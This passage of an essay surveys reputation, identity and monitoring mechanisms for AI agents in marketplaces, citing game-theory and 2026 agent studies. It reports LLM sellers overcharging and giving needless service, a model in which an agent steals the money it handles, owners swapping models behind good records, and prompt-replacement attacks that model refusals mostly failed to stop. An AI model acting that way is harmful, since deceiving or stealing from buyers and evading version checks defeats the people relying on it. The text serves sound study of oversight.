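*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) reports more mixed results from markets where sellers know more than customers about what the customers need. Among sellers instructed to value total welfare, reputation reduced overcharging and inadequate service but increased unnecessary service. The paper also found that repeated dealings did little to restrain dishonest sellers, because the language-model customers did not enforce honesty. Even a seller that responds to penalties has no reason to improve if its customers keep coming back.

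Hu and colleagues concede that today's services usually have identifiable operators who can bear the consequences. They expect this to change as agents hire other agents, leaving the people at the end of the chain to take the blame for decisions they had little control over. Some agents may have no responsible person, such as those that other agents create or that owners abandon but leave running.

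They answer several other objections:

- Companies have reputations without having bodies, but their shareholders can lose money and their managers can go to prison.
- Online reviews work for ordinary products because the goods don't silently change and manufacturers are liable for defects.
- Better training may give models steadier personalities, but operators can still copy and replace them.
- Models that keep learning would remember penalties, but their behaviour would also keep shifting.

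The answer about companies weakens the case made by Hu and colleagues. If penalties on the people behind a company are enough, penalties on the people behind an agent can be enough too, provided those people exist and control it. Ratings can also inform a buyer even when they deter nobody. If agent 17's configuration and kind of work stay the same, 200 good jobs are evidence about the next one, even if its owner doesn't care about the score. Their case is therefore strongest where configurations change unseen and nobody is accountable for the agent.

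### Why newcomers pay for cheap names

An operator can also escape a bad record by registering a new name. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies what happens when new names are free. Established players then can't tell honest newcomers from returning cheats, so they have to treat both with suspicion.

In their model, random pairs of players meet each round. Each player earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 2 and its partner loses 1. Everyone can see the history of every name. With permanent names, players can punish anyone who defected in the previous round, and almost everyone cooperates. When new names are free, a player can defect, earn 2 instead of 1, and return as a newcomer. If other players cooperated with newcomers, it could do this every round.

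Friedman and Resnick solve this by making newcomers "pay their dues". Newcomers cooperate, but established players defect against them in some rounds. Suppose newcomers replace a tenth of players each round, so players stay for ten rounds on average. By the paper's formula, established players must then defect against newcomers in about 58% of rounds. This lowers a newcomer's first-round payoff from 1 to about −0.05. The newcomer later recovers half of this loss by defecting against later newcomers, leaving a net loss of 0.53 out of a possible 10 over its stay.

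That is a loss of about 5%. If a fifth of players leave each round, the loss rises to 11%, because players have fewer rounds over which to spread their dues. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large market where players occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does substantially better. They also describe dues in real markets. For example, some eBay sellers shipped immediately to established buyers but waited for a newcomer's cheque to clear. A new translation agent might similarly have to deliver its first jobs before being paid.

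An entry fee can replace the dues, but it may keep out some honest players. Suppose a unit of money is worth a hundredth as much to rich players as to poor ones. The fee must then be about 111 to deter a rich player from defecting and buying a new name. A poor player gains at most 10 from its whole stay, so that fee would exclude every poor player.

Friedman and Resnick prefer limiting each person to one certified pseudonym per market. A trusted body checks the applicant's identity and signs the pseudonym without seeing it, as if signing the outside of an envelope with carbon paper inside. Players can then trust certified newcomers and refuse to cooperate with anyone uncertified. For AI agents, the certificate would have to belong to the owner, since an owner can create any number of agents. This would stop the owner from escaping a bad record, but the owner could still replace the model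 behind a good record.

### 200 good ratings and a new model

Suppose agent 17's new model does three in ten jobs badly, and raters report this accurately. The table shows the agent's score under three ways of counting the 200 old ratings.

| Jobs with the new model | Old ratings count fully | Old ratings count one tenth | Only the new version counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | no score |
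| 10 (7 good) | 99% | 90% | 70% |
| 20 (14 good) | 97% | 85% | 70% |
| 100 (70 good) | 90% | 75% | 70% |

If old ratings count fully, the agent still scores 90% after 30 bad jobs. Restarting the score when the model changes gives the right figure in this example, but with little evidence. After 14 good jobs out of 20, the new model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%.

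Restarting the record after an update would be a mistake if the new model were as good as the old one. After 200 good jobs out of 200, a buyer can be 95% confident that the agent fails less than 1.5% of the time, but after 20 out of 20, that limit is only 14%. An agent whose owner updates it every 20 jobs could never show that it fails less often than that, however well it worked. Counting old ratings at a tenth of their weight is a compromise, but the right discount depends on how much the two versions differ, which nobody knows in advance.

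A marketplace can find out sooner by testing the new version. If it assigns ten jobs that the owner can't choose or see beforehand, a model that fails 30% of such jobs has only a 3% chance of passing them all. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) proposes a similar rule, where changing the model behind a listing cancels the earlier evidence and triggers new checks.

Clearing the record at each version also gives owners a reason to release new versions. If version 2 has 14 good ratings out of 20, its owner can make a trivial change, call it version 3 and start with an empty record. The marketplace can discourage this by showing every earlier version's record next to the current one, so that buyers can see which versions failed and whether the owner keeps replacing them.

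### Detecting an unannounced change

An owner who switches an agent to a worse model to save money has no reason to announce it. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a system that compares an agent's model, tools and prompt with an approved set-up before it lets the agent act. In tests, every attempt to substitute a model succeeded without the system and failed with it. The system also stopped every attack that replaced the prompt, while the model's own refusals alone stopped 27%. These checks help a buyer only if someone she trusts controls them.

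*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) checks whether an agent's model has changed by replaying recorded inputs and comparing the outputs. A different model matched closely enough to pass on at most about 2% of prompts. If matches are independent, it would pass three prompts at most about once in 125,000 attempts. The check works only if the original model gives nearly the same answer each time it receives the same input.

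The buyer usually has less access, because the model runs on someone else's servers. For a coding agent in this situation, *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) compares the agent's messages and actions with samples from known models, while holding the surrounding software fixed. The result is behavioural evidence of which model is running, not proof, and it can be "unknown".

All these methods need a rule for which changes make an agent a new version. An agent's memory can change after every job, so a system that treated any difference as a new version would keep wiping the agent's record. If the system ignored memory, an owner could change the agent's conduct through the notes it reads without losing its record. Hu and colleagues leave this question open.

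### Comparing the remedies

Tying ratings to versions is only one possible remedy. The table compares it with three others.

| Remedy | If the model changes under a good name | If the owner drops a bad name | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings tied to versions | Buyers discount the old record, if they learn of the change | No protection | Honest updates lose evidence |
| Accountable owner | The owner still answers for the result | The record follows the owner | Someone must identify the owner and be able to penalise it |
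| Entry fee or deposit | Only a deposit helps, if someone detects bad work | Starting again costs money | Honest agents pay too |
| Live constraints | The limits still apply | The limits still apply | They cover only harms that someone can specify |

Deposits matter most when an agent handles other people's money. Gatta and colleagues show that a better reputation can make such an agent more dangerous, because it brings in more money to steal. Suppose an agent can either steal 70% of the money it handles in one round or stay honest and earn a 6% fee every round. If it values each round at 90% of the one before, the fees from staying honest are worth 60% of one round's business in total, so stealing earns more. At 95%, the fees are worth 120%, so staying honest earns more.

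An agent that steals must also pay to re-enter the market and rebuild its business. With the paper's baseline costs and slowly changing reputations, its formula implies that the less patient agent steals only when it handles more than about 45% of the maximum volume. If tying up a deposit costs 3% of its value per round, a deposit of about 8% of the money handled would deter theft at every volume. Even when nobody steals, larger deposits make business less profitable, which leads honest agents in the model to put less effort into quality. Friedman and Resnick note that a deposit, unlike an entry fee, also needs an authority to decide when the owner forfeits it.

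Arbel and colleagues propose to make owners accountable through "A-corps", companies that people own and AI agents run. Every official action would carry a digital certificate that can be traced to the company and its owners, and the company's assets would be available to pay for harm. They predict that the agents running an A-corp would guard its resources and share control only with agents that have the same goals, so each company would come to act as one stable agent. They argue for this prediction in theory but do not test it. Even if it is wrong, the link to an owner is useful because a buyer could check every agent the owner had run. The link helps less if the owner is abroad, has no money or hides behind other companies.

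Hu and colleagues propose making reputation unnecessary by binding each identity to its configuration, monitoring conduct continuously, and automatically restricting or stopping an agent that departs from its declared behaviour. Their design could still use ratings, because a changed configuration would trigger a new evaluation and a "reputation reset", which implies that each configuration has a reputation.

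Constraints work best against harms that a program can recognise. If the marketplace holds payment until a job passes its tests, and agent 17 cannot spend more than 6 units without approval, a new model can't get around those limits by inheriting 200 good ratings. But a spending limit doesn't make a translation accurate, so a buyer choosing between two agents under the same limits still needs evidence of how well each one translates.
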